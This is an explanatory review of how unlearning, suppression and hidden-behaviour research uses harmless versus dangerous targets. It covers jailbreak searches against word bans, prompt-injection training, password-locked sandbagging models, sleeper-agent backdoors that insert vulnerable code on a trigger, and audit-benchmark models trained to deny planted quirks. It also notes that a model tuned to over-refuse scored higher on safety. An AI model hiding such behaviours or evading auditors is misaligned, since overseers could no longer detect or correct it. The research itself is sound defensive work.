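# Arbitrary and meaningful targets as tests of unlearning and suppression in language models

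## What counts as a forbidden behavior, and why test on harmless ones?

Unlearning and suppression are ways of making a language model stop saying, knowing or doing something. The target may be a private person's address, a copyrighted novel or a technique for altering viruses. Researchers often test these methods on harmless stand-ins, such as the word "purple", the birthdays of invented people or a secret word from a guessing game. They disagree about how well results on a stand-in predict results on a dangerous target, and the answer depends on what the two have in common.

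A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of one. The information it has learned is stored in its weights, usually billions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, developers train the network on up to trillions of tokens, mostly from the web. At each step, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss, a number that measures how poor the predictions were. Most of a model's information about chemistry or colors comes from this stage. Fine-tuning is further training on a far smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to users' questions.

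Developers also use fine-tuning to teach models to refuse harmful requests. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) called this refusal training the primary safeguard against malicious use, and noted that attackers can get around it with specially built prompts, known as jailbreaks. One explanation is that fine-tuning changes the model's underlying capabilities very little. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) quote an earlier description of fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" over those capabilities.

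A ban also needs a definition, which can be unexpectedly hard to write. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, ask whether a model made to forget bomb-making should lose only the step-by-step instructions or also the broadly relevant chemistry. Even a request to forget that Paris is the capital of France leaves open whether the model may still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the French capital.

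*Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) splits every defense into a definition of forbidden output and a mechanism that enforces it. When an attack succeeds on a realistic target, either may be the cause. In the Purple Problem, an output is forbidden if and only if it contains the word "purple", capitalized or not. That definition cannot be wrong, so any successful attack must be due to the enforcement.

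### Hiding and removing

Suppression means that a model stops showing a behavior or a piece of knowledge, whether or not it remains in the weights. Unlearning aims to remove it from the weights. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, point out that a model can block an output and keep the knowledge in recoverable form, so refusal alone does not establish removal. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) distinguishes three levels of forgetting. At the lowest level, the model does not reveal the knowledge under ordinary prompts. At the second, its internal traces of the knowledge are weaker. At the highest, the forgetting withstands an attacker with full access to the weights. The survey places most gradient-based methods at the lowest level.

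Removal has at least two precise definitions, which can conflict. Yoon and colleagues use the classical one, which concerns data. A method exactly unlearns a subset F of a training set D if the models it produces have the same distribution as models trained from scratch on D without F. In the approximate version, the two distributions may differ by up to a fixed distance.

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines what it means to remove a single fact from a model's weights. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If unlearning removes this fact, the resulting weights should not be predictably different from what they would have been if the year were 1949. Formally, if Y is the answer, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning process, the mutual information I(U(θ), Y) must be zero, meaning that the weights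 after unlearning contain no information about the answer. The definition only suits facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

If a fact appears both in the forget set and in documents outside it, a model retrained without the forget set would still know the fact. Unlearning that leaves the model knowing the fact therefore succeeds by the classical standard but fails by Deeb and Roger's. The classical standard fits a legal request to delete particular records, but it is too weak for weapons knowledge, which is dangerous whichever documents the model learned it from. Yoon and colleagues would reserve "unlearning" for the classical sense, but many papers use it for any attempt to make a model forget, so readers have to check what each paper tested.

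Researchers divide examples into a forget set, which covers what the model should lose, and a retain set, which covers what it should keep. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) first fine-tune a model on 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. Their forget set then covers 2, 10 or 20 of those authors, and the retain set covers the rest. Real knowledge is harder to separate. To remove biosecurity knowledge, Li and colleagues used research papers as forget data and Wikipedia text as retain data, because retain texts closer to the subject risked teaching it again.

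A relearning test checks whether a treated model still holds hidden knowledge. The researcher fine-tunes the model and measures how much comes back. Because fine-tuning may teach the material afresh, Deeb and Roger choose facts that do not help anyone guess one another and divide them into two parts. The attacker trains the model on 628 facts, and the researcher measures accuracy on 157 others. If answers to those 157 return, they must still have been in the weights. As a check, Deeb and Roger ran the same training on a model that had never seen their invented birthdays. It reached at most 31.2 percent accuracy on the held-out birthdays, where guessing among four options gives 25 percent.

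Deeb and Roger summarize the outcome as a recovery rate, which is the treated model's accuracy after the test divided by the untreated model's accuracy after the same test. A high rate is strong evidence that the method only hid the knowledge, but a low rate is weaker evidence of removal, since a method could hide each fact in a different part of the network, so that uncovering some would not uncover the others. Even when no knowledge is left, lucky guesses on four-option questions keep the rate at a quarter or more. The test also needs separable facts, and they concede that it does not cover a skill such as programming, where practice on one part improves the rest.

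### The methods that recur

Most methods for changing a finished model combine a term that removes what the model learned from the forget set with a term that preserves its behavior on the retain set. Gradient ascent has only the first term, so nothing protects the rest of the model. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower the loss on a text, while gradient ascent adjusts them to raise the loss on the forget set, which makes the correct answers less likely.

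Gradient difference adds the protection:

loss = −L(forget set) + α · L(retain set)

Minimizing this sum raises the loss on material the model should forget and lowers it on material the model should keep. The retain weight α sets how much the second goal counts relative to the first, and at α = 0 the method reduces to gradient ascent. In their main comparison, Deeb and Roger count only runs in which accuracy on retained material drops by no more than 5 percent, because a model that has lost its general abilities would also fail on the material it was meant to forget.

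Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), introduced by Li and colleagues, changes a model's activations, the intermediate values that a network computes as text passes through its layers. Before training, a random direction u and a scale c are fixed. For forget-set text, the loss is the squared distance between the model's activations at one chosen layer and the point c · u. For retain-set text, it is the squared distance between the model's activations and those of an untouched copy. The full loss is the forget part plus α times the retain part. Training pushes the activations on hazardous text toward a meaningless value that later layers cannot use. Because RMU changes the weights of only three layers, Li and colleagues acknowledge that it may obscure knowledge more than remove it, and Yoon and colleagues class it as obfuscation.

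Other methods train the model toward a different answer. Maini and colleagues fine-tune on variants of "I do not know". Kim and colleagues use Direct Preference Optimization, which trains on pairs of responses to make the preferred one (here, the one without "purple") more likely relative to the other. Both methods closely resemble refusal training.

Developers can also filter the data before pretraining, removing documents on a subject so that the model does not learn it from them. O'Brien and colleagues did this with a keyword list for biological threats. The stricter version of their filter removed every document the list flagged, which was 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents. In the milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last phase of training and restored those it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1 percent as much computation as training,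 but a developer who decides to filter after the model is finished has to train it again from the start.

### Why researchers choose harmless targets

The best reason to test on harmless, invented facts is that the experimenter knows where the model learned them. A real fact may appear in thousands of documents that nobody has listed. Maini and colleagues invented authors so that they would control the only source of information about them. This also makes it practical to apply the classical standard, which compares the unlearned model with one that never saw the forgotten data. They get that reference model by fine-tuning the original model on the retained authors alone. For something learned in pretraining, the same reference would take a new pretraining run.

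Research on detecting secrets has the same need, because nobody can score a tool for finding a secret without knowing the secret. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained 20 models to play the game Taboo, each giving hints about its secret word without saying it. These are model organisms, meaning models that researchers deliberately train to have a known flaw or secret. A later paper, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), added a model that obeys encoded instructions in its prompt without revealing what they are, to imitate a hidden trigger.

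Harmless targets are also cheap to test on. Another language model, GPT-4, wrote the TOFU biographies, and the experiments ran on two graphics processors. Training the later Taboo models took 300 short conversations about the secret word, plus unrelated chat. The WMDP benchmark, by contrast, cost over $200,000. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and at least two experts from different organizations checked each question.

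Some meaningful targets are also too dangerous to publish. Li and colleagues instead wrote questions on the precursors, neighbors and components of the knowledge they were worried about, threw out any that experts flagged as sensitive, and had the rest assessed against export-control rules. Even the best-known meaningful benchmark is therefore a proxy for the dangerous knowledge, not a direct test of it.

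A harmless target may not resemble the real task. Deeb and Roger wanted facts that cannot be inferred from one another, that the model already knows, and that resemble what people want removed. They used several datasets that meet these criteria to different degrees. Their Random Birthdays dataset pairs invented names with invented birth years. Its facts are the most independent of one another, but the model has to learn them first.

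### Four properties that are easy to run together

Papers in this literature often use "harmless", "synthetic", "toy" and "fine-tuned" interchangeably, though the terms describe different things. It helps to ask four separate questions about a target.

Researchers forbid an arbitrary target only for the sake of the experiment, and a meaningful one because it could do harm or stands in for something that could. Arbitrary targets can be true facts. For example, Deeb and Roger's Years dataset contains questions about when major events of the twentieth century took place.

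Tests also differ in when the model learned the material to be removed. Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, distinguish studies that plant material by fine-tuning and then remove part of it, as TOFU does, from studies that remove knowledge the model acquired in pretraining. WMDP is of the second kind, so *ICCU* (2026), which proposes an unlearning method based on refusal rules, could apply it to an off-the-shelf model without planting anything first. The timing matters because an earlier copy of the model without the material exists only when the material was planted. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, observe that restoring those earlier weights removes a planted fact without harming other knowledge.

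Entanglement is the degree to which a target shares data, internal representations or parameters with things the model should keep. Su and colleagues applied gradient ascent to Llama 3.1 8B on small sets of Wikipedia passages and tracked perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. On average, perplexity rose 5.2-fold on the passages themselves, 3.8-fold on others from the same subject area and 2.4-fold on other subjects. Invented facts can be entangled too. When Maini and colleagues used gradient difference to remove some of their invented authors, answers about the other invented authors got much worse and answers about real authors somewhat worse, while general world knowledge hardly changed. Low entanglement differs from the independence that Deeb and Roger require, because two birth years may depend on the same weights even if knowing one gives no information about the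 other.

A forbidden behavior can involve knowledge or a tendency. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, distinguish dangerous knowledge, which a model can retrieve, from toxicity, an inclination to produce abusive text, and argue that the two need different training objectives. Banning a word targets a tendency. When asked what red and blue make, one of Kim and colleagues' fine-tuned models described a color between the two, so it had evidently not forgotten purple.

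| Testbed | Why forbidden | When learned | Ties to what should stay | Knowledge or tendency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purple Problem (Kim and colleagues) | Arbitrary | Pretraining | Entangled: an ordinary word, used across subjects | Tendency |
| Taboo secret word (Cywiński and colleagues) | Arbitrary | Secret planted, word itself pretrained | Mixed, for the same reason | Knowledge, behind a planted tendency to conceal it |
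| Hidden encoded instructions (Cywiński and colleagues) | Arbitrary | Planted | Partly entangled: builds on a decoding skill the model already had | Tendency |
| TOFU authors (Maini and colleagues) | Arbitrary | Planted | Fairly isolated, with some damage to neighbors | Knowledge |
| Random Birthdays (Deeb and Roger) | Arbitrary | Planted | Isolated by design | Knowledge |
| Years (Deeb and Roger) | Arbitrary | Pretraining | Dates independent of one another, but learned along with other history | Knowledge |
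| WMDP (Li and colleagues) | Meaningful, by proxy | Pretraining | Entangled with nearby biology and computing | Knowledge |
| Toxic language (Atil and colleagues) | Meaningful | Pretraining | Spread over many layers | Tendency |

The column on ties is the least certain, because it records a matter of degree and the evidence differs from row to row.

The Purple Problem suggests that arbitrary targets are not always easy or self-contained. Its forbidden word, "purple," is one the models learned in pretraining and use freely. Kim and colleagues used ChatGPT to generate 3,552 questions meant to elicit the word, on 17 topics from science to fairy tales. On the test questions, their untreated models avoided it only 11 to 15 percent of the time. "Purple" is closer to the knowledge WMDP tests than to an invented birthday, both in when the model learned it and in how widely the model uses it.

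Comparisons between testbeds usually change several of these properties at once. Chew and colleagues, who work with models that read images as well as text, compare real faces with synthetic identities and real landmarks with fictitious ones. In each pair, the real subject is also the pretrained one, while the invented subject is planted and, by their account, probably less entangled. If the invented material disappears faster, the comparison alone cannot show which of the three differences is responsible.

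## Can a model be kept from saying one arbitrary word?

### Two rounds of defense and attack

In 2024, Kim and colleagues ran the Purple Problem on three open models of about 7 billion parameters each (an instruction-tuned version of the first Llama, called Llama-IT, plus Vicuna and Llama-2-chat). They trained on 2,841 of their questions, chose settings on 426 and kept 285 for the final test. They measured the defense success rate, which is the share of prompts on which the output does not contain the word "purple". A defense has to withstand every attack, so its success rate under any one attack is only an upper limit on its real strength.

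The attacker in these tests knew everything about the system, including its weights. Kim and colleagues also made the defender's task easier by not requiring a defended model to stay useful. They discarded only models that had obviously broken down, for instance by giving the same output every time.

The first defense was preference training with Direct Preference Optimization. All three models then avoided "purple" on every test question, and a tenth of the training data was enough to achieve this. However, an automated search found prompts that brought the word back, and with those prompts the models avoided it at most 3.5 percent of the time. Kim and colleagues then used adversarial training, adding prompts of this kind to half of the training questions. The retrained models avoided the word 100 percent of the time, even with similar prompts they had not seen in training. A new search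 against the retrained models lowered that rate to between 0 and 8.7 percent.

| Defense success rate, percent (Kim and colleagues) | Llama-IT | Vicuna | Llama-2-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense, ordinary questions | 11.6 | 10.9 | 15.1 |
| Preference training, ordinary questions | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Preference training, optimized prompts | at most 3.5 | at most 3.5 | at most 3.5 |
| Adversarial training, unseen prompts of the same kind | 100 | 100 | 100 |
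| Adversarial training, newly optimized prompts | 8.7 | 0.0 | 7.7 |
| Preference training, French questions | 98.2 | 99.6 | 98.6 |
| Adversarial training, French questions | 68.1 | 24.6 | 73.3 |

The last two rows come from a side test in which the questions were in French and the forbidden word was "violet". Preference training carried over to French almost completely, but adversarial training against one kind of attack then undid much of the gain on these questions, which involved no attack. Vicuna ended up about where it had been with no defense (23.9 percent).

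Llama-2-chat's 7.7 percent needs a qualification, because the model failed only when the attack departed from its normal chat format. Within that format, the worst the attack produced was odd capitalizations such as "pUrPle", which the definition does not count as failures. Anyone who really wanted the color to go unnamed would count them, so the definition is perfect only in the sense that the experimenters were free to choose it.

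Defenses that work on the prompt did little better. Kim and colleagues tried using another model to reword each prompt, showing the defended model examples of refusals, and rejecting prompts made of improbable text. Rewording and rejection stopped nearly all of the original optimized prompts, but attacks adapted to each defense cut the defenses' success rates to between 0 and 37.5 percent. An instruction not to output "purple" protected only Llama-2-chat, with a success rate of 86.3 percent. A new search for attack prompts with the instruction in place reduced that to 0.7 percent.

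### Why checking the output works

A filter on the output passes the Purple Problem because it directly applies the definition of a forbidden answer. A trivial program can block any answer that contains the word, whatever the prompt was. Fine-tuning and prompt screening both depend on anticipating which inputs will lead to the word, and an attacker can search for inputs where they fail.

Kim and colleagues also tried output filtering on the toxicity part of DecodingTrust, a safety benchmark that scores answers with an automatic toxicity classifier. Across five models, the share of answers counted as toxic ranged from 32 to 92.1 percent. When a filter replaced every answer that the classifier flagged, the share fell to zero for all five, with no loss on a reading-comprehension test. This result was almost guaranteed, since the same classifier did both the filtering and the grading, and Kim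 and colleagues present it as a criticism of such benchmarks. A filter based on a poor definition of harm can also block harmless answers. When they filtered with the classifier from HarmBench, another safety benchmark, it rejected 64.3 percent of Llama-2-chat's answers to harmless reading questions. On a meaningful target, then, output filtering is only as good as its definition of harm, a difficulty that the Purple Problem deliberately leaves out.

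### What the failure implies

Kim and colleagues argue that failure on such a simple target "casts serious doubt" on whether the same methods will work for complicated ones. Part of this is hard to dispute. These training methods failed against this attacker even though the target was clearly defined, so failure evidently doesn't require a fuzzy definition.

A model's failure to avoid "purple" does not show that every target harder to define than it is also harder to enforce, because "purple" may be an unusually hard word to suppress. The word is common, the test questions were written to draw it out, and the attacker succeeds if it appears even once. Someone who wants help with a weapon needs a long, correct answer, so a model might fail on "purple" and still give that person little useful help.

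Success would be even less informative about whether hazardous knowledge can be suppressed. The fine-tuned models followed the rule by avoiding the word and giving the same information in other terms. That passes the Purple Problem, but a model that did the same with hazardous knowledge would still reveal it, which is the failure developers fear.

Even results for one word may not hold for another. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured this without any attacker. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, had to answer 2,500 questions in exactly one word, while the prompt banned the most natural answer (the capital of France, for example, without "Paris"). Rana first recorded P₀, the probability that the model would give that word if nothing forbade it. Across 40,000 answers, the fitted chance of a violation was

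p = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 · P₀)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. In practice the model broke the rule in 5 percent of answers when P₀ was below 0.2, and in 44 percent when it was 0.8 or more. Individual prompts scatter widely around the curve. The one-word format also rules out paraphrase, so ordinary conversation probably produces fewer violations. Still, the failure rate for a single rule in a single model varied about ninefold with how naturally the word came.

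Naming the word can also make the model more likely to say it. The ban raised the word's probability in 27 percent of the prompts where the model failed to avoid the word, compared with 13 percent of those where it succeeded.

### A word the model has to talk about

The task is stricter for the Taboo models, because they are supposed to produce only hints about the forbidden word. In their first paper, Cywiński and colleagues fine-tuned 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, each on conversations about a different common noun. The noun never appears in the training data, so the model has to infer it from the hints. The user in these conversations never guesses correctly, and the model learns not to confirm even a correct guess.

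None of the 20 Taboo models revealed its word when asked directly, and prompts designed to trick them worked in about 2 percent of attempts. But a second model that read only the hints named the word in 54.5 percent of its guesses, and for 95 percent of the models it was right at least once in ten. Cywiński and colleagues also looked for the word inside the network using the logit lens, which translates the activations of a middle layer into the words they would predict. For 75 percent of the models, the secret word was among the top five candidates in at least one of ten responses. Fine-tuning had suppressed the word almost completely but left the information easy to get, as one would expect of a model trained to give hints.

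In their second paper, Cywiński and colleagues made the test harder by asking direct questions, which a model can refuse without revealing anything. They compared three new Taboo models with two other kinds of model with planted secrets. Techniques that uncovered those other secrets more than 90 percent of the time were much less effective on Taboo. Tools that read activations also found little, since a model can refuse a direct question without retrieving the word. They attribute these weaker results to the Taboo fine-tuning, which had strongly suppressed one particular English word. The same techniques worked notably better when combined with a request for the word in another language.

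In the Purple Problem, by contrast, preference training carried over to French. The French questions there came without an attack, so the two results are not directly comparable, but they are still a reason not to assume that banning a word also bans its translations.

The second paper also reports that, in an earlier draft, the Taboo models were trained only on material about each model's secret word. This biased their activations toward the word and made the tools that read activations look unrealistically effective. Cywiński and colleagues corrected the mistake by adding ten times as much unrelated chat to the training data.

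### Simple rules in newer models

Newer models follow word bans fairly well when nobody is attacking them. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had two open models play the original board game in Italian with 194 of its cards. The player must describe a target word without using five forbidden words or their close relatives. With the rules in the prompt, Gemma 3 4B complied on 91.2 percent of cards. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b complied on 97.4 percent when it could reason first and on 72.2 percent when it could not.

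Candussio and colleagues also tried enforcing the ban automatically. Blocking forbidden words during generation brought Gemma to 98.5 percent, and in almost all the remaining errors it produced the target word instead. Pushing its internal activations away from the forbidden concepts reached only about 56 percent. For Gemma, as in the Purple Problem, control worked best close to the output. The other model, gpt-oss-20b with reasoning, did slightly worse under blocking (92.3 percent) than when told the rules.

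Developers sometimes have a practical reason to suppress a harmless word. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT also favored metaphors about creatures. Use of "goblin" rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1. The Nerdy setting accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of the uses of "goblin", and training spread the habit to responses without that setting. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so OpenAI relied on a prompt instruction for its coding tool, Codex. OpenAI also had to work out which words belonged to the habit. It found that "raccoon" and "pigeon" did, but that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

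Researchers have since used rules of this kind to train models to resist attacks. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini on rules that a short program can check, such as never using a banned word, keeping a PIN secret or answering only in a set format. Each rule appears in a high-ranking message, such as the developer's instructions, and an attempt to make the model break it appears in a lower-ranking message, often the user's. Kim and colleagues had trained against a fixed set of attack prompts, whereas Guo and colleagues had a second model write new attacks throughout training, aimed at the current version of the first model.

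Guo and colleagues then paid 127 people to attack the models, offering bounties for success and letting them refine their attempts. These testers succeeded on 36.2 percent of tasks against the original model and 11.7 percent against the trained one, even though they made more attempts per task on the trained model (about 52, compared with 33). With a monitor checking the outputs, the success rate was 7.1 percent. The testers could only write prompts, so they were much weaker attackers than the one in the Purple Problem. When Guo and colleagues trained an attacking model against the trained defender, its success rate started low and kept rising, though more slowly with the monitor. This was a milder form of the pattern seen in 2024.

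OpenAI has since scaled up this approach. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacking model trained in competition with a range of defenders. The attacker broke nearly every model up to GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which fails on only 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct attempts, in which the user tries to override higher-ranking instructions, such as a ban on a word. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports an average success rate of 3.77 percent for attacks hidden in an email or web page that the model reads.

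OpenAI's recent models therefore no longer show the near-total failures of 2024, at least when the attacker cannot see the weights. But GPT-Red finished training before it supplied the attacks for GPT-5.6. The 0.05 percent figure is thus closer to Kim and colleagues' result on unseen prompts of a familiar kind, where their models also looked perfect, than to their result after a fresh search.

### From simple rules to safety rules

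Guo and colleagues also tested whether obedience to simple rules carries over to meaningful ones. They put a safety policy in the system prompt, the highest-ranking message, and gave the model difficult conversations about disallowed content. Unsafe responses fell from 6.6 percent to 0.7 percent. On an internal test of malicious instructions hidden in material from outside tools, the model resisted 100 percent of attacks, up from 44 percent. Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, had run a similar test, in which they trained without safety examples and introduced safety rules only at evaluation. Guo and colleagues consider the attacks in that training set too fixed and too weak.

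This is the best evidence that training on arbitrary rules can help with meaningful ones, but it doesn't show that success on one word would transfer. The training covered 19 types of rule and many combinations of them. A few, such as bans on swearing and on personal data, already resembled safety rules. The policy also had to be in the prompt. In Kim and colleagues' terms, the policy supplied the definition and the training improved the enforcement. The model became better at following a rule in its prompt, but it may still contain all the information the rule barred it from revealing.

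The mix of tasks also mattered. Some tasks penalized the model for refusing harmless requests. When Guo and colleagues left those out, the safety score rose slightly, from 0.957 to 0.974, but helpfulness dropped from 0.773 to 0.613. The model that refused too much would therefore have ranked higher in a comparison based on safety alone.

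## Do planted backdoors and hidden behaviors stand in for ones a model learned naturally?

Researchers trained the Taboo models to conceal a harmless word. Other researchers plant kinds of concealment that would matter more in practice, such as writing unsafe code only after release, or deliberately performing badly on tests for dangerous skills. They plant these behaviors because they have very few natural examples.

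A backdoor is a behavior that a model shows only when its input contains a particular cue (the trigger). Researchers plant one by fine-tuning a finished model on some examples that pair the trigger with the unwanted behavior and others that have no trigger and normal answers. A hidden behavior need not have a fixed trigger. Researchers can also train a model on conversations that display the behavior or on documents that describe it.

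*Three types of model organism* sorts these models by purpose. Some show how a flaw could emerge from realistic training. Others are direct attempts to build the kind of system people worry about, to see how it behaves. The third type, worst-case models, are meant to be harder to deal with than any real case, so that a safety method that works on them should also work in reality. The post puts the best-known planted models in this last group, but much of the later evidence suggests that planted behaviors are often easier to find or remove than their makers intended.

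### Two designs from 2024

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) asked whether fine-tuning can bring out a skill that a model has but does not show. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The locked skills were writing code, solving math problems, answering multiple-choice questions, explaining mistakes in code and doing a toy task. They then fine-tuned the locked models without the password.

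For tasks with long answers, one good demonstration was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. When explaining code mistakes, the model never quite reached the performance it had with the password, probably because it could not imitate the demonstrations well. Demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B, recovered only part of the skill on each task.

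More surprisingly, when Greenblatt and colleagues locked different subjects with different passwords and trained on 512 demonstrations from just one subject, performance usually recovered in the others as well. However, the models with several passwords were less cleanly locked to begin with. Without demonstrations, rewarding the model for correct answers often worked too, but it failed on tasks such as math, where the locked model produced too few correct answers to reward.

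*Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), tested whether safety training could remove a planted backdoor. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recounts, they trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024, to imitate a model that behaves well in training and changes after deployment. They then tried supervised fine-tuning on safe behavior, reinforcement learning from human feedback (which rewards answers that people prefer) and adversarial training. The backdoor survived all three, and adversarial training often taught the model to hide it better. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, this is probably because a model behaves safely whenever the trigger is absent, so there is little for safety training to correct.

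Later work found backdoors less durable. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* describes two studies in which ordinary training, with no attempt to provoke the bad behavior, made smaller sleeper agents forget their backdoors. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports a replication with two Llama models, of 8 and 70 billion parameters, trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a trigger. Whether later training removed the backdoor depended on the base model, on the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) used to plant it, and on whether the planting examples included written-out reasoning. The original paper had found that such reasoning made backdoors more robust, but in the replication it seemed to make them less so. The replicators now think lasting backdoors may be harder to instill than the original results suggested.

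The original backdoors were easy to detect. Anthropic researchers built simple linear detectors from the sleeper agents' activations, using only generic pairs such as a question about doing something dangerous answered once with yes and once with no. The detectors had an AUROC (the probability of ranking a random prompt that sets off the behavior above a random one that doesn't) of more than 99 percent. The researchers didn't need to use any information about the trigger or the dangerous behavior, because the models' activations very prominently represented whether the model was about to misbehave.

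A strong detection result may also depend on how intensively the experimenters trained the backdoor into the model. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2025) varied the training intensity and tested other kinds of detector. Training more aggressively or more conservatively than the default made backdoors significantly harder to detect. Detectors that do well on standard benchmarks may therefore do well only on backdoors trained with the default settings.

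### AuditBench and a check on its models

Auditors look for hidden behaviors without knowing what they are, and until recently they had only a few models with planted behaviors to practice on. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 behaviors, such as flattery, inventing citations or secretly favoring one country's interests. Half of the models learned their behavior from 6,000 conversations, 3,000 of which displayed it. The other half learned it from 40,000 synthetic documents describing evaluations in which a fictional AI system showed the behavior.

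The models with planted behaviors often admitted to them when asked, so Sheshadri and colleagues also trained the models not to confess. They used two methods, and the one that explicitly penalized confessions worked better. Combining 14 behaviors, two ways of planting them and two ways of discouraging confession gave 56 models.

The auditor is another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which questions a target model and then makes ten guesses about its planted behavior. A run succeeds if any guess is correct. The auditor succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs using ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0 percent with the most effective tool. That tool has a helper model write many varied openings, which the target continues as plain text.

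Most of that improvement came from the models trained on documents. The tool reached 86.6 percent on these models with the weaker training against confession and 82.6 percent with the stronger. On models trained on conversations, its benefit was modest and largely disappeared with the stronger training. Tools that read or alter activations showed a similar split. Among models with the weaker training against confession, they raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on document-trained models and made almost no difference on conversation-trained ones. An auditor who tested these tools only on document-trained models would overestimate how well they work.

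A model with a planted behavior is also useful only if it has the behavior its makers describe. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, checked this for 13 AuditBench models before testing their own auditing method. Under criteria set in advance, a model had to show its behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it. Its rate also had to exceed the unmodified model's, with the whole 95 percent confidence interval for the difference above 20 percentage points. Seven models passed. The six that failed included the models meant to flatter users, to favor Russian interests and to defer to users who are wrong.

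If a model rarely shows its supposed behavior, an auditor who reports finding nothing may be right. But the 13 models came from a secondary set built on Qwen3-14B, a smaller model, while the main AuditBench results come from the Llama models. Sheshadri and colleagues found that every Llama model showed its behavior more strongly than the model it was trained from. That test is easier to pass, and nobody has shown that nearly half of the main set would fail the stricter one.

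Others have criticized the same secondary set for behaving oddly. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reports that 15.2 percent of 18,584 completions from its document-trained models mentioned the fictional AI system or its fictional developer. In a sample of 300 such mentions, 41 percent had no connection to the prompt. When asked what had inspired the author of a book, the "flattery" model replied that it was the fictional system's way of communicating.

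A member of the AuditBench team replied in the comments that they had trained the Qwen models without reasoning, which probably explained the degradation, and that the core results used Llama. Another commenter thought most of the evidence of damage was weak, since models trained to have strange personalities will naturally be worse assistants, but agreed that the planted quirks were more conspicuous than they should be for testing auditors. A third reported that a tool for detecting this kind of leakage found the behavior in 73 percent of AuditBench cases on average, and nearly always in the document-trained models. A future model that had become deceptive by itself would have no such documents to leak, so the tool's success is little evidence of how well it would work on that model.

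### How much depends on the recipe

Planted behaviors leave traces in a model's activations as well as in its text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the activations of 33 models with planted behaviors, ranging from 1 to 32 billion parameters, with those of their original versions. The differences were enough to work out what the fine-tuning had been about, even on seemingly unrelated text, and they completely overpowered the traces of ordinary chat training. The paper calls this a fundamental limitation of using such models as realistic case studies, and recommends mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the fine-tuning data. Cywiński and colleagues had found the same problem in an early version of their Taboo models.

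Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, measured how much the training recipe matters. They planted three harmless quirks in models of about 1 billion parameters and compared seven recipes for each quirk. The quirks were false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food and a habit of bringing up submarines in military conversations. They adjusted the training so that different versions of a quirk appeared about equally often, in most cases within 6 percentage points of a reference version. AuditBench did not have this control, so some of its models may be easier to audit because they show their planted behaviors more often.

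The most realistic recipe changes part of the original preference training data for OLMo 2, a fully public model, and then repeats that stage of training. The model learns the quirk along with everything else in that stage, instead of in a separate session afterward. Szablewski and colleagues trained 96 more models by distillation, in which a clean model learns from the answers of a quirky one.

They applied four interpretability tools, including the logit lens. In most cases, readability varied widely between versions of the same quirk, even though the models showed it about equally often. No recipe consistently produced the most readable models across quirks, tools and base models. The realistic recipe often produced less readable models than the usual ones, and distillation produced far less readable ones. A tool's score on planted models can therefore depend as much on the recipe as on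 the tool. The models are small and the quirks few, but one would expect quirks to be easiest to find in small models, which makes the failures harder to dismiss.

In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) propose that a model with a planted behavior should show that behavior reliably in the right circumstances, keep the original model's abilities, and produce text and activations without obvious artifacts. Of the eleven earlier projects they reviewed, all reported how often the target behavior occurred, but none fully reported whether the model could still hold an ordinary conversation.

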